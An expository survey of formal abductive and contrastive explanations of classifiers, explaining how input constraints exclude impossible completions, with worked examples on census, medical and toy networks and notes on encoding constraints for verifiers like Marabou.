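# Input constraints and out-of-distribution completions in formal explanations of classifiers

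## What a formal explanation guarantees, and for which inputs

A formal explanation of a single decision by a machine-learning classifier is a set of input features, such as a patient's temperature and age, with a mathematical proof that the classifier's output stays the same if those features keep their values, whatever values the other features take. Researchers began computing such explanations for neural networks around 2018 as an alternative to heuristic methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate the importance of features from samples or local approximations and don't prove anything about the classifier.

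The guarantee covers every combination of values for the remaining features, including combinations that no real person or thing could have. A proof about a medical classifier may depend on how it classifies a pregnant man. Some researchers therefore add a condition on the input, called a constraint, that restricts the proof to inputs that can occur.

### Definitions

A classifier takes an input with a fixed list of features and returns one of several classes. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it may take. The feature space, F, is the set of all combinations of one value per feature. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) treats the classifier as a function κ that assigns a class to each point of F. Let v be the input to explain and c = κ(v) its class.

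Now choose a set S of features. A completion of S is a full input that keeps the features in S at their values in v and fills in the others in any way at all. S is a sufficient set if every completion has class c:

for all x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then κ(x) = c.

The set of all features is always sufficient, since its only completion is v itself, but it is useless as an explanation. An abductive explanation is therefore a minimal sufficient set, one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Some authors call it a sufficient reason or a prime implicant explanation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed, with the rest of v fixed, to change the output.

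The formula contains no probabilities, so a completion with a different class refutes sufficiency whether it describes half the population or no one. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, write somewhat loosely that formal methods assume features to be "independent and uniformly distributed". Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish methods that set the free features to one fixed baseline, methods that draw them from a distribution and require the class to hold with high probability, and methods that require the class to hold for all their values. Formal explanations are of the last kind and usually cover the whole of each domain, although some authors admit only completions within a small distance of v.

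### How a program finds the proof

Checking completions one at a time soon becomes infeasible, and with real-valued features there are infinitely many. A verifier instead uses an encoding of the classifier to search for an input that has the kept features at their observed values but is assigned a class other than c. If such an input exists, the set of kept features is not sufficient. If the verifier establishes that none exists, it has proved that the set is sufficient.

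*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoding for networks of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. The encoding represents such a network as a system of linear inequalities with a yes-or-no variable for each hidden neuron, and standard optimisation software can solve this system exactly.

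Sometimes a few sums can prove that the prediction stays the same on every completion, without the exact search. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy network with three inputs, which on the input (0, 1, 1) scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. Suppose the second and third inputs are fixed at 1 and the first can take any value from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron adds twice the first input, twice the second and once the third, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output puts class 1 between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55, so class 2 scores higher on every completion. Ranges computed this way can be wider than the true ones, so if the two classes' ranges had overlapped, the exact search would still have been needed to determine whether class 2 always scores higher.

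The procedure in Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, finds an abductive explanation using one verifier query per feature. It starts with all the features and goes through them once, checking whether the current set would still be sufficient without each one. If so, it removes the feature permanently; otherwise it keeps it. One pass is enough because removing features only adds completions, so a feature that was indispensable when checked is still indispensable at the end.

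The result has no redundant feature, but it may not be the shortest explanation. Take a classifier with three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 when (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ holds, and the input (1, 1, 1). If the loop tests x₃ first, it drops x₃ and ends with {x₁, x₂}. If it tests x₁ first, it ends with {x₃}. Guaranteeing the smallest set is much harder. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that for general neural networks it can take exponentially many verifier queries, each of them NP-hard. Most work on neural networks therefore uses the set the loop returns, even though it may not be the smallest.

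These explanations are valid proofs, but they can be long, and a person learns little from a list of 20 features. In their 2026 experiments on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets, Ignatiev and colleagues took an average of 1.5 seconds to explain a prediction by boosted trees, and the explanations averaged 9 features. For small neural networks, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, the explanations had a mean of almost 20 features and a median of 15, in datasets with about 27 features on average.

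### Hitting sets

A theorem relating the two kinds of explanation partly explains this length. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set shares at least one feature with every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any feature would break that property. The theorem adapts Raymond Reiter's result from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

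One half of the duality is that every sufficient set S shares a feature with every contrastive explanation Y. By definition, some input differs from v only on features in Y and gets another class. If S and Y had no feature in common, that input would agree with v on all of S, so S would not be sufficient. In the three-feature example, changing the output at (1, 1, 1) requires switching off x₃ together with either x₁ or x₂, so the contrastive explanations are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. The minimal sets that share a feature with both are {x₃} and {x₁, x₂}, the same two that the loop found.

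An abductive explanation must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, so if a contrastive explanation has only one feature, every abductive explanation must include it. Such cases are common. In the 2026 experiments, contrastive explanations had a median size of one for both trees and networks. A single completion that differs from v in one feature can therefore force that feature into every abductive explanation of the decision, and the definition does not require that completion to be realistic.

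### An example, and its odd completions

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of the *adult* dataset, a standard collection of census records in which the task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Their classifier is a decision list, in which the first rule that applies gives the answer:

1. If status is married, at least 50k.
2. Otherwise, if sex is male and relationship is not husband, under 50k.
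3. Otherwise, at least 50k.

The prediction to explain is for a separated man who dropped out of school, works in a service job for at most 40 hours a week, and is listed as "not in family" under relationship. Rule 2 applies, and the output is under 50k.

Suppose the domains contain only the values in the example's six sample records: four levels of education, three statuses, four occupations, four relationships, two sexes and three bands of working hours. The feature space then has 1,152 points, and the deletion loop runs as follows.

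| Feature tested | Completions to cover | Completion with the other output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 4 | none | drop |
| Status | 12 | married man, "not in family" | keep |
| Occupation | 16 | none | drop |
| Relationship | 64 | separated husband | keep |
| Sex | 32 | separated woman, "not in family" | keep |
| Hours | 48 | none | drop |

The abductive explanation is {status, relationship, sex}. Each of these three features is also a contrastive explanation by itself, so every abductive explanation must include all three, and testing the features in any other order would have given the same set.

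The last query, which certifies the final set, covers 48 separated men outside a family, with varying schooling, jobs and hours, all of them plausible. The odd cases appear earlier, among the completions that kept features in the explanation. The separated woman is plausible. The married man "not in family" is less clearly so, though he might work in another city, and a constraint that excludes him makes status unnecessary in the explanation. The separated husband breaks the rule "husband implies married", which Yu and colleagues extract from the sample records. But those records contain only one husband, and in ordinary speech a separated man may still be a husband. Whether he is impossible depends on how the census defined its columns. The relationship query also had to cover 16 separated men whose relationship is "wife", but they get the same output as the man being explained, so they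 did not affect the result.

### Impossible, unseen and rare

Statisticians have long had names for part of this distinction. When they cross-classify people by many attributes, most cells of the table are empty. An empty cell is a structural zero if nobody could belong in it, and a random or sampling zero if somebody could but nobody in the data does. For structural zeros, *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021) cites work by Bishop and colleagues from 1975. Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq (2026), in *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes*, give the example of a child with a driver's licence.

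Some inputs are impossible purely because of the encoding. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, note that a month is usually coded as twelve yes-or-no features. Only 12 of the 4,096 combinations, those with exactly one "yes", represent a month. Impossible cells can also make up most of a real table, often more than 90 to 95 percent of it according to *Disclosure risk assessment with Bayesian non-parametric hierarchical modelling* (2024).

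Possible inputs that were never sampled are absent from a dataset, just as impossible ones are. Tang, Lu and Feng (2025), in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, pooled Korean travel surveys covering 1,066,319 people with 13 attributes. Of the roughly 197 million possible combinations of attribute values, 264,005 occur in the data. The rest are not necessarily impossible, since a million people could fill little more than half a percent of the combinations even if no two were alike. The researchers then drew a 5 percent sample, whose 30,820 combinations accounted for 56 percent of the people in the full data. Treating every combination missing from the sample as impossible would have ruled out the other 44 percent.

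Rare inputs do occur, and the classifier will receive them. In the Korean data, 0.31 percent of people commute by taxi and 0.42 percent are between 85 and 90, so an 87-year-old who takes a taxi to work is unusual but not contradictory. Whether a rare combination is also unseen depends largely on luck and sample size. If ten of the million people share a combination, a 5 percent sample has about a 60 percent chance of missing them all. The machine-learning term "out-of-distribution" describes an input unlike those the data come from, but does not specify which of these kinds it is.

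Even careful authors blur the line between inputs that are impossible and inputs that are only unseen or rare. Gorji and Rubin give "pregnant implies woman" as a constraint, but also two drugs that doctors never prescribe together, although a doctor could start doing so. Abbasi and colleagues define structural zeros as logical impossibilities, yet count a combination as feasible only if it appears in their survey. The distinction matters in practice because excluding impossible inputs from the proof removes the guarantee for no one whose data are correct, while excluding unseen or rare inputs removes it for some real, correctly recorded people whom the classifier will have to classify.

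### Why the full feature space is the default

A proof over the full feature space doesn't require sorting inputs in this way. It concerns only the classifier, so anyone with the model can check it without the training data or domain knowledge, and it stays true when the population changes. The statement it proves is always well defined because, as Gorji and Rubin observe, common learning methods produce classifiers with an output for every combination of feature values, including meaningless ones. Multivariate statistics has also traditionally used the full space. *Testing the fit of relational models* (2016) describes the usual sample space in that field as the product of the variables' ranges.

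A guarantee over the full input space is also useful in practice, because a database can contain records of people who could not exist. If a clerk ticks the wrong box and records a man as pregnant, the classifier will still return a decision, and the guarantee will cover it. Bassan and colleagues recommend strict sufficiency for safety-critical systems on similar grounds, since any counterexample may matter in those systems.

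The default assumes nothing about how features combine, but it does assume a domain for each feature, which someone has to declare. Gomes and colleagues give the example of a height feature that runs from 0.5 to 2.1 metres. A proof over that range does not cover a person 2.2 metres tall. A wider range would add completions, any of which might require another feature in the explanation.

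## How a constraint changes the definition of an explanation

Declaring a domain restricts the values of one feature at a time, so it can't exclude an impossible combination of values that are each legitimate, such as "man" and "pregnant". A constraint φ can exclude the combination because it is a condition on the whole input x, with φ(x) true exactly when x is permitted.

### Treating the classifier as undefined

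Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat the classifier as having no output on inputs that violate the constraint. A trained classifier still returns an output for such an input, such as a pregnant man, but they disregard it. Circuit designers have worked this way since the 1950s. If a combination of signals never reaches a circuit, the circuit's output for that combination doesn't matter, so the designer can pick whichever output makes the circuit simplest. In their 2021 preprint, Gorji and Rubin credit this work as an inspiration for their definition.

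As before, let v be the input to explain and c its class. A set S is sufficient under φ if every permitted completion has class c:

for all x in F: if φ(x) is true and xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then κ(x) = c.

A constrained explanation for an input v is a minimal set X of features such that every permitted input that agrees with v on X has the same class as v. A constrained contrastive explanation is a minimal set Y of features such that some permitted input differs from v only on features in Y and has another class. The input v must itself be permitted, or the first definition becomes vacuous. For example, if the constraint rules out pregnant men and v describes one, then no permitted input has all of v's features, and the full set of features would count as sufficient for any class.

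Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, reached the same definition at about the same time, though they were mainly interested in which families of classifiers have explanations that a program can find quickly. Gorji and Rubin work with yes-or-no features and two classes. Yu and colleagues then extended the definition to any classifier that a program can encode in logic. In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues listed domain constraints among the existing extensions of formal explanation.

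Gorji and Rubin justify the definition by four requirements on an explanation that takes a constraint into account:

- D1: it depends on what the classifier and the constraint mean, and not on how someone has written them down.
- D2: it does not depend on the classifier's outputs for impossible inputs.
- D3: if there is no constraint, it is an ordinary abductive explanation.
- D4: it leaves out whatever the constraint already implies.

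D2 is the requirement that ordinary explanations do not meet, as an example from Cooper and Marques-Silva shows. Doctors may prescribe a medicine to everybody who has the flu, except pregnant women. A programmer could write this as rule A, "flu, and not both a woman and pregnant", or as rule B, "flu, and not pregnant". The two rules give different results only for pregnant men with the flu. Under both rules, Alice, who is pregnant and has the flu, cannot have the medicine, and Bob, who also has the flu, can.

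| Decision | Rule | Explanations over the full feature space | Explanations if no man is pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, refused | A | {sex, pregnancy} | {pregnancy} |
| Alice, refused | B | {pregnancy} | {pregnancy} |
| Bob, prescribed | A | {flu, sex}, {flu, pregnancy} | {flu, sex}, {flu, pregnancy} |
| Bob, prescribed | B | {flu, pregnancy} | {flu, sex}, {flu, pregnancy} |

Over the full feature space, the explanation of Alice's refusal depends on how the programmer phrased the rule. With the constraint, it doesn't, because the two rules give the same decision for every person who can exist. However, under rule B the constraint gives Bob an additional explanation that mentions his sex, which rule B never uses. This explanation is logically correct, but it makes D4 look like an overstatement. For D4, Gorji and Rubin prove only that every ordinary explanation contains a constrained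 one, which doesn't prevent superfluous constrained explanations from appearing beside it.

### "Constraint implies output"

Most explanation software expects a classifier with an output for every input, so someone has to fill in the undefined ones. Gorji and Rubin prove that the right way is to give every impossible input the class being explained. In logical notation the program explains the formula

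φ(x) → κ(x) = c,

which is true if x is impossible or has class c. The ordinary abductive explanations of this formula are exactly the constrained explanations of the decision. An impossible completion can no longer act as a counterexample, because the formula is true for it, and nothing has changed for the permitted completions.

If we instead explain the conjunction "φ(x) and κ(x) = c", that is, "this input is possible and has class c", every impossible completion becomes a counterexample, because the formula is false for every impossible input. A sufficient set would then have to guarantee that the input is possible as well as that the classifier outputs c. For Alice, {pregnancy} would fail even under rule B, because one completion is a pregnant man. Her explanation would grow to {sex, pregnancy}, which is longer than it would be if the constraint were ignored.

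One-hot encodings, which turn a feature with several values into one yes-or-no feature per value, make this much worse. A month, for example, becomes twelve features. If an explanation leaves any of them free, flipping that feature produces an input with two months or none. With the conjunction, every explanation must therefore include all twelve, even if the classifier ignores the month.

Inputs that violate the constraint must be assigned the same class as the decision being explained, so positive and negative decisions need different modified classifiers. Cooper and Marques-Silva say that an explanation under a constraint C is an ordinary explanation of the classifier "τ or not C", where τ is true for positive decisions. This is right for Bob, whose decision is positive. For Alice, who was refused the medicine, the modified classifier would give it to every pregnant man. Pregnant men would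 then be counterexamples to her refusal, and {pregnancy} would again fail to explain it. Cooper and Marques-Silva later avoid the problem by reversing the sign of a penalty term for negative decisions, and Gorji and Rubin avoid it by swapping the two classes before applying the formula.

Deleting the redundant parts of an ordinary explanation after computing it is easy enough for a constraint like "pregnant implies woman", but constraints can interact in ways that hide the redundancy. Gorji and Rubin give the example of a company that shortlists graduates according to which of four courses they took: logic, knowledge representation, probability and AI. The university requires every student to take probability or logic, AI requires probability, and knowledge representation requires AI or logic. Only 9 of the 16 combinations of courses satisfy these rules. One graduate took logic and knowledge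 representation, and the ordinary explanation of the shortlisting is that pair. With the constraints, knowledge representation is enough. A student who took it without logic must have taken AI, and therefore probability, and the classifier shortlists that combination too. Finding this redundancy requires combining two rules and checking the classifier's output, so inspecting the explanation alone would not reveal it.

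### Fewer inputs, easier proofs

The effect of a constraint on explanation length follows from a fact about a set of inputs A and a smaller set B inside it.

1. Suppose S is sufficient over A, so every completion of S in A has class c.
2. Every completion of S in B is also in A.
3. So every completion of S in B has class c, and S is sufficient over B.

The argument uses nothing about the classifier or the constraint.

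An ordinary abductive explanation X is sufficient over the whole feature space, so it is also sufficient over the permitted inputs. It may no longer be minimal, since some feature may have been there only to exclude an impossible counterexample. Running the deletion loop on X with the constraint switched on leaves a constrained explanation, so every abductive explanation contains a constrained one, as Gorji and Rubin, Yu and colleagues, and Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, all prove. The shortest constrained explanation is therefore never longer than the shortest ordinary one.

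A constraint can shorten an explanation, and there is no general limit on how much. For example, if a classifier outputs 1 only when all of its n features are 1, the ordinary explanation of that output has n features. Under the constraint that the first feature can be 1 only when all the others are, the first feature alone is an explanation.

For contrastive explanations, the containment is reversed. If Y is a constrained contrastive explanation, some permitted input changes the output by changing only features in Y. That input is also in the full feature space, so changing those features can change the output there too. A smaller subset of Y might be enough in the full space, because impossible inputs are also allowed. So every constrained contrastive explanation contains an ordinary one, and a constraint can make the smallest contrastive explanation larger but never smaller. Yu and colleagues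 call this surprising, but defend the longer explanations by arguing that an ordinary contrastive explanation is correct only if every combination of feature values is possible. If a shorter explanation is supported only by an impossible input, such as a pregnant man, it is little help in working out what would change a real decision.

The ways of filling in the undefined outputs differ in how many impossible inputs they assign to class c. The conjunction assigns none of them to c, the bare classifier assigns some, and the implication assigns all. Assigning more inputs to c leaves fewer counterexamples, so every explanation computed with the conjunction contains one computed by ignoring the constraint, which in turn contains one computed with the implication.

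### Where the converses fail

It would be convenient if a constraint did nothing except trim explanations that already existed. Yu and colleagues show that this is false, with a majority vote among three yes-or-no features a, b and c. The classifier outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. For the input (1, 1, 0) the only ordinary abductive explanation is {a, b}. Now add the constraint that if c is 0, then a and b are both 1. Five of the eight inputs satisfy it:

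| a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only permitted input with c = 0 is the one being explained, so {c} is a constrained explanation. The table shows that {a} and {b} are too. But the only ordinary explanation is {a, b}, which does not contain c. {c} is also an odd explanation to give somebody, because the classifier treats c = 0 as a vote against the output 1. It explains that output only because the constraint guarantees the two votes in favour whenever c = 0.

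The counterexample for contrastive explanations is a classifier that reports whether a + b + c is odd or even. For the input (1, 1, 1), the sum is odd and changing any one feature makes it even, so the ordinary contrastive explanations are {a}, {b} and {c}. Under the constraint a = b, a and b can change only together, which preserves the parity, so {c} is the only constrained contrastive explanation. No constrained contrastive explanation contains {a} or {b}, so these two have disappeared rather than grown into larger explanations. Yu and colleagues write that such cases did not arise in their experiments.

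### What the constraint leaves intact

The hitting-set duality also holds between constrained abductive and constrained contrastive explanations. This needs no new proof, because the duality holds for every classifier, and the formula φ(x) → κ(x) = c is a yes-or-no classifier whose ordinary abductive and contrastive explanations are the constrained ones.

In the majority vote example without the constraint, the contrastive explanations are {a} and {b}, and the only minimal hitting set, which must share a feature with both, is {a, b}. With the constraint, the only permitted input with output 0 is (0, 0, 1), which differs from (1, 1, 0) in all three features. The only contrastive explanation is then {a, b, c}, so the minimal hitting sets are {a}, {b} and {c}, which matches the table.

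The deletion loop still works for the same reason, and it still needs one query per feature. Gorji and Rubin prove that if a program can build the implication in polynomial time, finding a constrained explanation is as hard as finding an ordinary one, up to a polynomial factor.

### The decision list again

Yu and colleagues apply the definition to the separated man whom the decision list classifies as under 50k. His ordinary explanation was {status, relationship, sex}. They add the constraint that a man who is "not in family" is separated. This rule forbids 96 of the 1,152 points in the small feature space, all of which describe men outside a family who are married or have never married. The deletion loop, in the same order as before, now runs as follows.

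| Feature tested | Permitted completions | Permitted completion with the other output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 4 | none | drop |
| Status | 4 | none | drop |
| Occupation | 16 | none | drop |
| Relationship | 160 | separated husband | keep |
| Sex | 64 | separated woman, "not in family" | keep |
| Hours | 48 | none | drop |

The explanation shrinks to {relationship, sex}. The final query covers the same 48 separated men as the longer explanation, so nobody who satisfies the rule loses a guarantee. Over the full feature space, however, {relationship, sex} has 144 completions, and the classifier gives the other output for 48 of them, the married men outside a family. The shorter explanation therefore depends on the rule being correct.

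There is reason to doubt the rule, because it rules out men who live outside a family and have never married, and there are plenty of them. It generalises from one man, since the only man "not in family" among the six sample records is the one whose prediction needs explaining. It is also stronger than necessary. A constraint that men outside a family are not married would shorten the explanation just as much, because the decision list already puts never-married men outside a family under 50k. That constraint would exclude half as many combinations, and the ones it excludes are less plausible than the rest.

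The constraint also changes the contrastive explanations, which were {status}, {relationship} and {sex} without it. It removes {status}, because the only status that changes the output is "married", and the rule forbids a married man outside a family. Yu and colleagues report that the larger set {status, relationship} replaces it. Changing both features to make the man a married husband does change the output, but the set is not minimal, because changing only the relationship to "husband" already gives at least 50k, and the single rule permits separated husbands. The correct contrastive explanations under that rule are {relationship} and {sex}. This agrees with the duality, since {relationship, sex} is the only minimal set that shares a feature with both.

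Their answer becomes correct if "husband implies married" is also a constraint. Separated husbands are then impossible, and the contrastive explanations are {sex} and {status, relationship}. By duality, the man now has two abductive explanations, {sex, status} and {sex, relationship}. The additional rule added an alternative explanation here but didn't shorten any.

### Head injuries

Gorji and Rubin tested their definition on data from CRASH, a trial of corticosteroids for people with head injuries. Using 6,945 cases with complete records, they trained and tested a decision tree that predicts whether a patient will have made a moderate or full recovery after six months, rather than dying or being left with a severe disability. The tree was right for 75.69 percent of the test cases.

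The data have eleven input variables. Six are yes-or-no, and the other five are categorical: age in seven groups, eye response in four categories, motor response in six, verbal response in five and pupils in three. One-hot encoding turns the categorical variables into 25 yes-or-no features, which brings the total to 31 with the original six. The constraint requires exactly one "yes" among the features for each categorical variable. Of the roughly 2.1 billion points in the feature space, 161,280 satisfy it, or about one in 13,000.

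The tree predicts recovery for a patient in age group 1 with motor category 5 and pupil category 1. The patient follows a branch with five tests. The only ordinary abductive explanation has four items: not in age group 6, not in age group 7, motor category 5, pupil category 1. The constraint allows an explanation with three: age group 1, motor category 5, pupil category 1. This explanation fails over the full feature space because a completion can put the patient in age groups 1 and 6 at once. If the conjunction replaced the implication, the explanation would have to fix all 25 one-hot features.

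The three-item explanation includes "age group 1", which is not in the ordinary four-item explanation, so it can't be produced by dropping items from the longer one. As in the majority vote, the constraint makes a new explanation valid, and the four-item explanation remains valid too. The four-item explanation applies to more people because it covers age groups 1 to 5 (6,400 permitted inputs), while the three-item one covers only group 1 (1,280). Gorji and Rubin see no basis for preferring either without further assumptions about what makes an explanation good, so they report both.

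According to the preprint version, the constraint gives this patient eight explanations, only two of which differ in meaning. "Motor category 5" can become a denial of the other five motor categories, "pupil category 1" can become a denial of the other two, and the age item has the two versions already described, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The longest explanation consists of nine denials, and it is minimal because removing any one of them would break the guarantee. A deletion loop that tested the three "yes" items first would drop them all, since each follows from the denials and the constraint, and would end with those nine denials. Without the constraint, it would have returned four items. The theorem about length applies to the shortest explanation, which a program that computes only one explanation may not find.

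If the program had treated age as one feature with seven possible values, fixing it at group 1 would have excluded groups 6 and 7, and {age, motor response, pupils} would have been an ordinary explanation without any constraint. The one-hot rule is as safe as a constraint can be, but it contains no medical knowledge and only corrects a side effect of the encoding. Gorji and Rubin's other case study, on tic-tac-toe boards, also uses constraints from the rules of the game.

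For the head-injury tree, they also compared the shortest explanations across many inputs. Most inputs had an explanation of at most two items, so they plotted only the other 5,440 of the 109,120 inputs.

| Items in the shortest explanation | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 56% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% |
| 5 | 44% | 7% |

These percentages imply that the average falls from about 4.2 items to 3.5. This reduction is useful, but it concerns the 5 percent of inputs with the longest explanations. For the other 95 percent, there was little left to shorten. The 109,120 inputs are presumably the permitted combinations of values for which the tree predicts recovery. They can't be patients, since the dataset has only 6,945 cases. Each combination counts once, no matter how many patients share it, if any, so the percentages describe the tree rather than the people in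 the trial.

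## How constraints are written into the solver's query

The deletion loop sends a solver one query per feature, and the constraint has to be part of every query. For a network of ReLU neurons, testing a set S means searching for numbers that satisfy five groups of conditions at once:

1. Every feature in S keeps its observed value: xᵢ = vᵢ.
2. Every other feature stays within its range: lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ.
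3. The input is permitted: φ(x) is true.
4. The numbers inside the network are the ones it would compute from x. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and outputs h = max(0, z), and the output layer gives a score yⱼ for each class j.
5. Some class j other than c scores at least as high as c: yⱼ ≥ y_c.

Any solution is a permitted completion that refutes S. If no solution exists, S is sufficient under φ.

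This gives the same result as explaining the formula "constraint implies output", without building a modified classifier. The last condition treats a tie as a counterexample because solvers for linear inequalities work with ≤ rather than <. At worst, a tie leaves an unnecessary feature in the explanation.

VNN-LIB is the standard language for such queries, and many verifiers support it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives it a formal grammar. A condition can combine comparisons with "and" and "or", and the comparisons can add, subtract and multiply input values. The grammar has no "implies", but "if A, then B" can be written as "not A, or B", and a comparison can be negated by reversing it. Version 2.0 also allows several networks in one query, so a second network can serve as the constraint. Version 1.0 had the same connectives and arithmetic, but Roy and colleagues report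 that solvers implemented incompatible variants of it. A solver may therefore reject a constraint that the language can express.

### A network with two features

Take a network with one hidden neuron and two features between 0 and 1:

score = x₁ − 0.2 − 2·max(0, x₂ − x₁).

It outputs class 1 if the score is positive. The input (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.4, so it has class 1. Suppose that x₂ can never exceed x₁, perhaps because x₂ counts some part of what x₁ counts. To test whether x₁ alone is sufficient, the solver looks for numbers that satisfy

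- x₁ = 0.6 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- x₂ ≤ x₁
- z = x₂ − x₁ and h = max(0, z)
- x₁ − 0.2 − 2h ≤ 0.

The second line is the constraint, written in VNN-LIB 2.0 as `(assert (<= X[1] X[0]))`, with indices starting at 0. Without it, x₂ = 1 is a solution, since the score at (0.6, 1) is −0.4. The constraint prevents z from being positive, so h is 0, the score is 0.4 and no solution exists. The table gives the lowest possible score for each choice of fixed features.

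| Fixed features | Lowest score, no constraint | Lowest score with x₂ ≤ x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x₁ | −0.4, at (0.6, 1) | 0.4 |
| x₂ | −1, at (0, 0.4) | 0.2, at (0.4, 0.4) |
| none | −2.2, at (0, 1) | −0.2, at (0, 0) |

Without the constraint, the only explanation is {x₁, x₂}. With it, {x₁} and {x₂} are both explanations, and the deletion loop returns whichever feature it tests second. The empty set is not an explanation in either case, because (0, 0) is a permitted input that belongs to the other class.

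In this example the constraint also makes the query easier. Once x₁ is 0.6, the constraint narrows x₂ to between 0 and 0.6, which settles the hidden neuron before any search. Marabou, an open-source verifier that several explanation tools use, does this in preprocessing. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a step that repeatedly passes bounds through all the constraints and replaces each neuron it can settle with a linear equation.

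### What each kind of constraint costs

Marabou belongs to a family called SMT solvers, which combine case analysis with a procedure for the individual cases. That procedure builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard way to decide whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution. A ReLU is not linear, but it becomes linear in each of two cases, z ≤ 0 with h = 0 and z ≥ 0 with h = z. A mixed-integer solver such as Gurobi expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For the neuron above, where z lies between −1 and 1, the inequalities are

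h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ a, h ≤ z + 1 − a.

The solver first lets the variable a take any value between 0 and 1, and splits into the cases a = 0 and a = 1 only if necessary. With n unsettled neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, so how much a constraint adds to the solving time depends mainly on whether it adds more cases.

A linear inequality such as x₂ ≤ x₁ adds one row to the system without adding any cases. Marabou's programming interface accepts linear inequalities over any of the inputs.

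Yes-or-no features add work for the solver because a network verifier treats inputs as real numbers. The range 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 therefore allows a value of 0.5 for whether a patient is pregnant. Excluding such values takes the condition "x = 0 or x = 1", which may add another case split. A one-hot code for the month needs twelve of these conditions and the equation d₁ + … + d₁₂ = 1. The equation keeps the number of cases at 12, because setting one column to 1 forces the others to 0. When several codes are free, their numbers of cases multiply. The five categorical variables in the head-injury data have 7 × 4 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 2,520 joint values, although a solver can usually rule out many of them together.

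An if-then rule between yes-or-no features is just a linear inequality. "Pregnant implies woman" becomes p ≤ w, and "if a and b, then c" becomes a + b − 1 ≤ c. Such rules add no cases beyond those the features already need. Rules about numerical features do. "If x₁ ≥ 0.5, then x₂ ≤ 0.3" means that x₁ < 0.5 or x₂ ≤ 0.3, and the solver has to consider both possibilities. A mixed-integer solver can do this with a new variable b that must be 0 or 1:

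x₁ ≤ 0.5 + 0.5b and x₂ ≤ 1 − 0.7b.

With b = 0, x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂ is free. With b = 1, x₂ is at most 0.3 and x₁ is free. In the worst case, r such rules multiply the number of cases by 2ʳ, but many of these cases disappear in practice. For example, when the loop fixes x₁ at 0.6, the rule reduces to x₂ ≤ 0.3. Constraints can therefore slow a solver down or speed it up. Yu and colleagues measured speed-ups with rules mined from data.

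How someone writes a constraint can also determine whether others can check the proof. When Marabou finds that a query has no solution, it can produce a certificate, which is a tree of cases with a short algebraic contradiction at the end of each branch. Wu and colleagues list "or" conditions among those that certificates cover, but not rounding. Writing the constraint as "x = 0 or x = 1" therefore allows a certificate, while writing an equivalent condition that rounds x to a whole number does not.

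### Relaxed constraints

A relaxed constraint permits every input the exact one permits, plus some others. People relax constraints because the exact version may be too slow for their solver or impossible to express in it. The proof stays sound because it still covers every input the exact constraint permits, but the additional inputs can lengthen the explanation.

In the two-feature network, if the constraint lets x₂ exceed x₁ by up to t, fixing x₁ alone is sufficient only if t is below 0.2, and fixing x₂ alone only if t is below 1/15. Both one-feature explanations are therefore sufficient at t = 0.05, but only {x₁} is at t = 0.1. At t = 0.3, both features are needed, as they are without the constraint. A program can sometimes recover the smaller explanations by checking each counterexample against the exact constraint and, if the counterexample violates it, repeating the query with a tighter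 constraint.

A constraint that is too strict is dangerous. If someone writes x₂ ≤ x₁ − 0.1 by mistake, the proof no longer covers the permitted input (0.6, 0.55).

A common relaxation lets yes-or-no variables take fractional values. In the rule about x₁ and x₂ above, letting b vary between 0 and 1 leaves only the inequality 1.4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.7. The point (0.75, 0.65) satisfies the inequality but breaks the rule. One-hot codes have the same problem. Suppose a network reads a colour as three columns r, g and b, and scores it as |r − b| + g − 0.5, which two ReLU neurons can compute. Red, green and blue all score 0.5, so the output never changes and the explanation is empty. A mixture of half red and half blue scores −0.5, so if the solver allows mixtures, the explanation has to include the colour.

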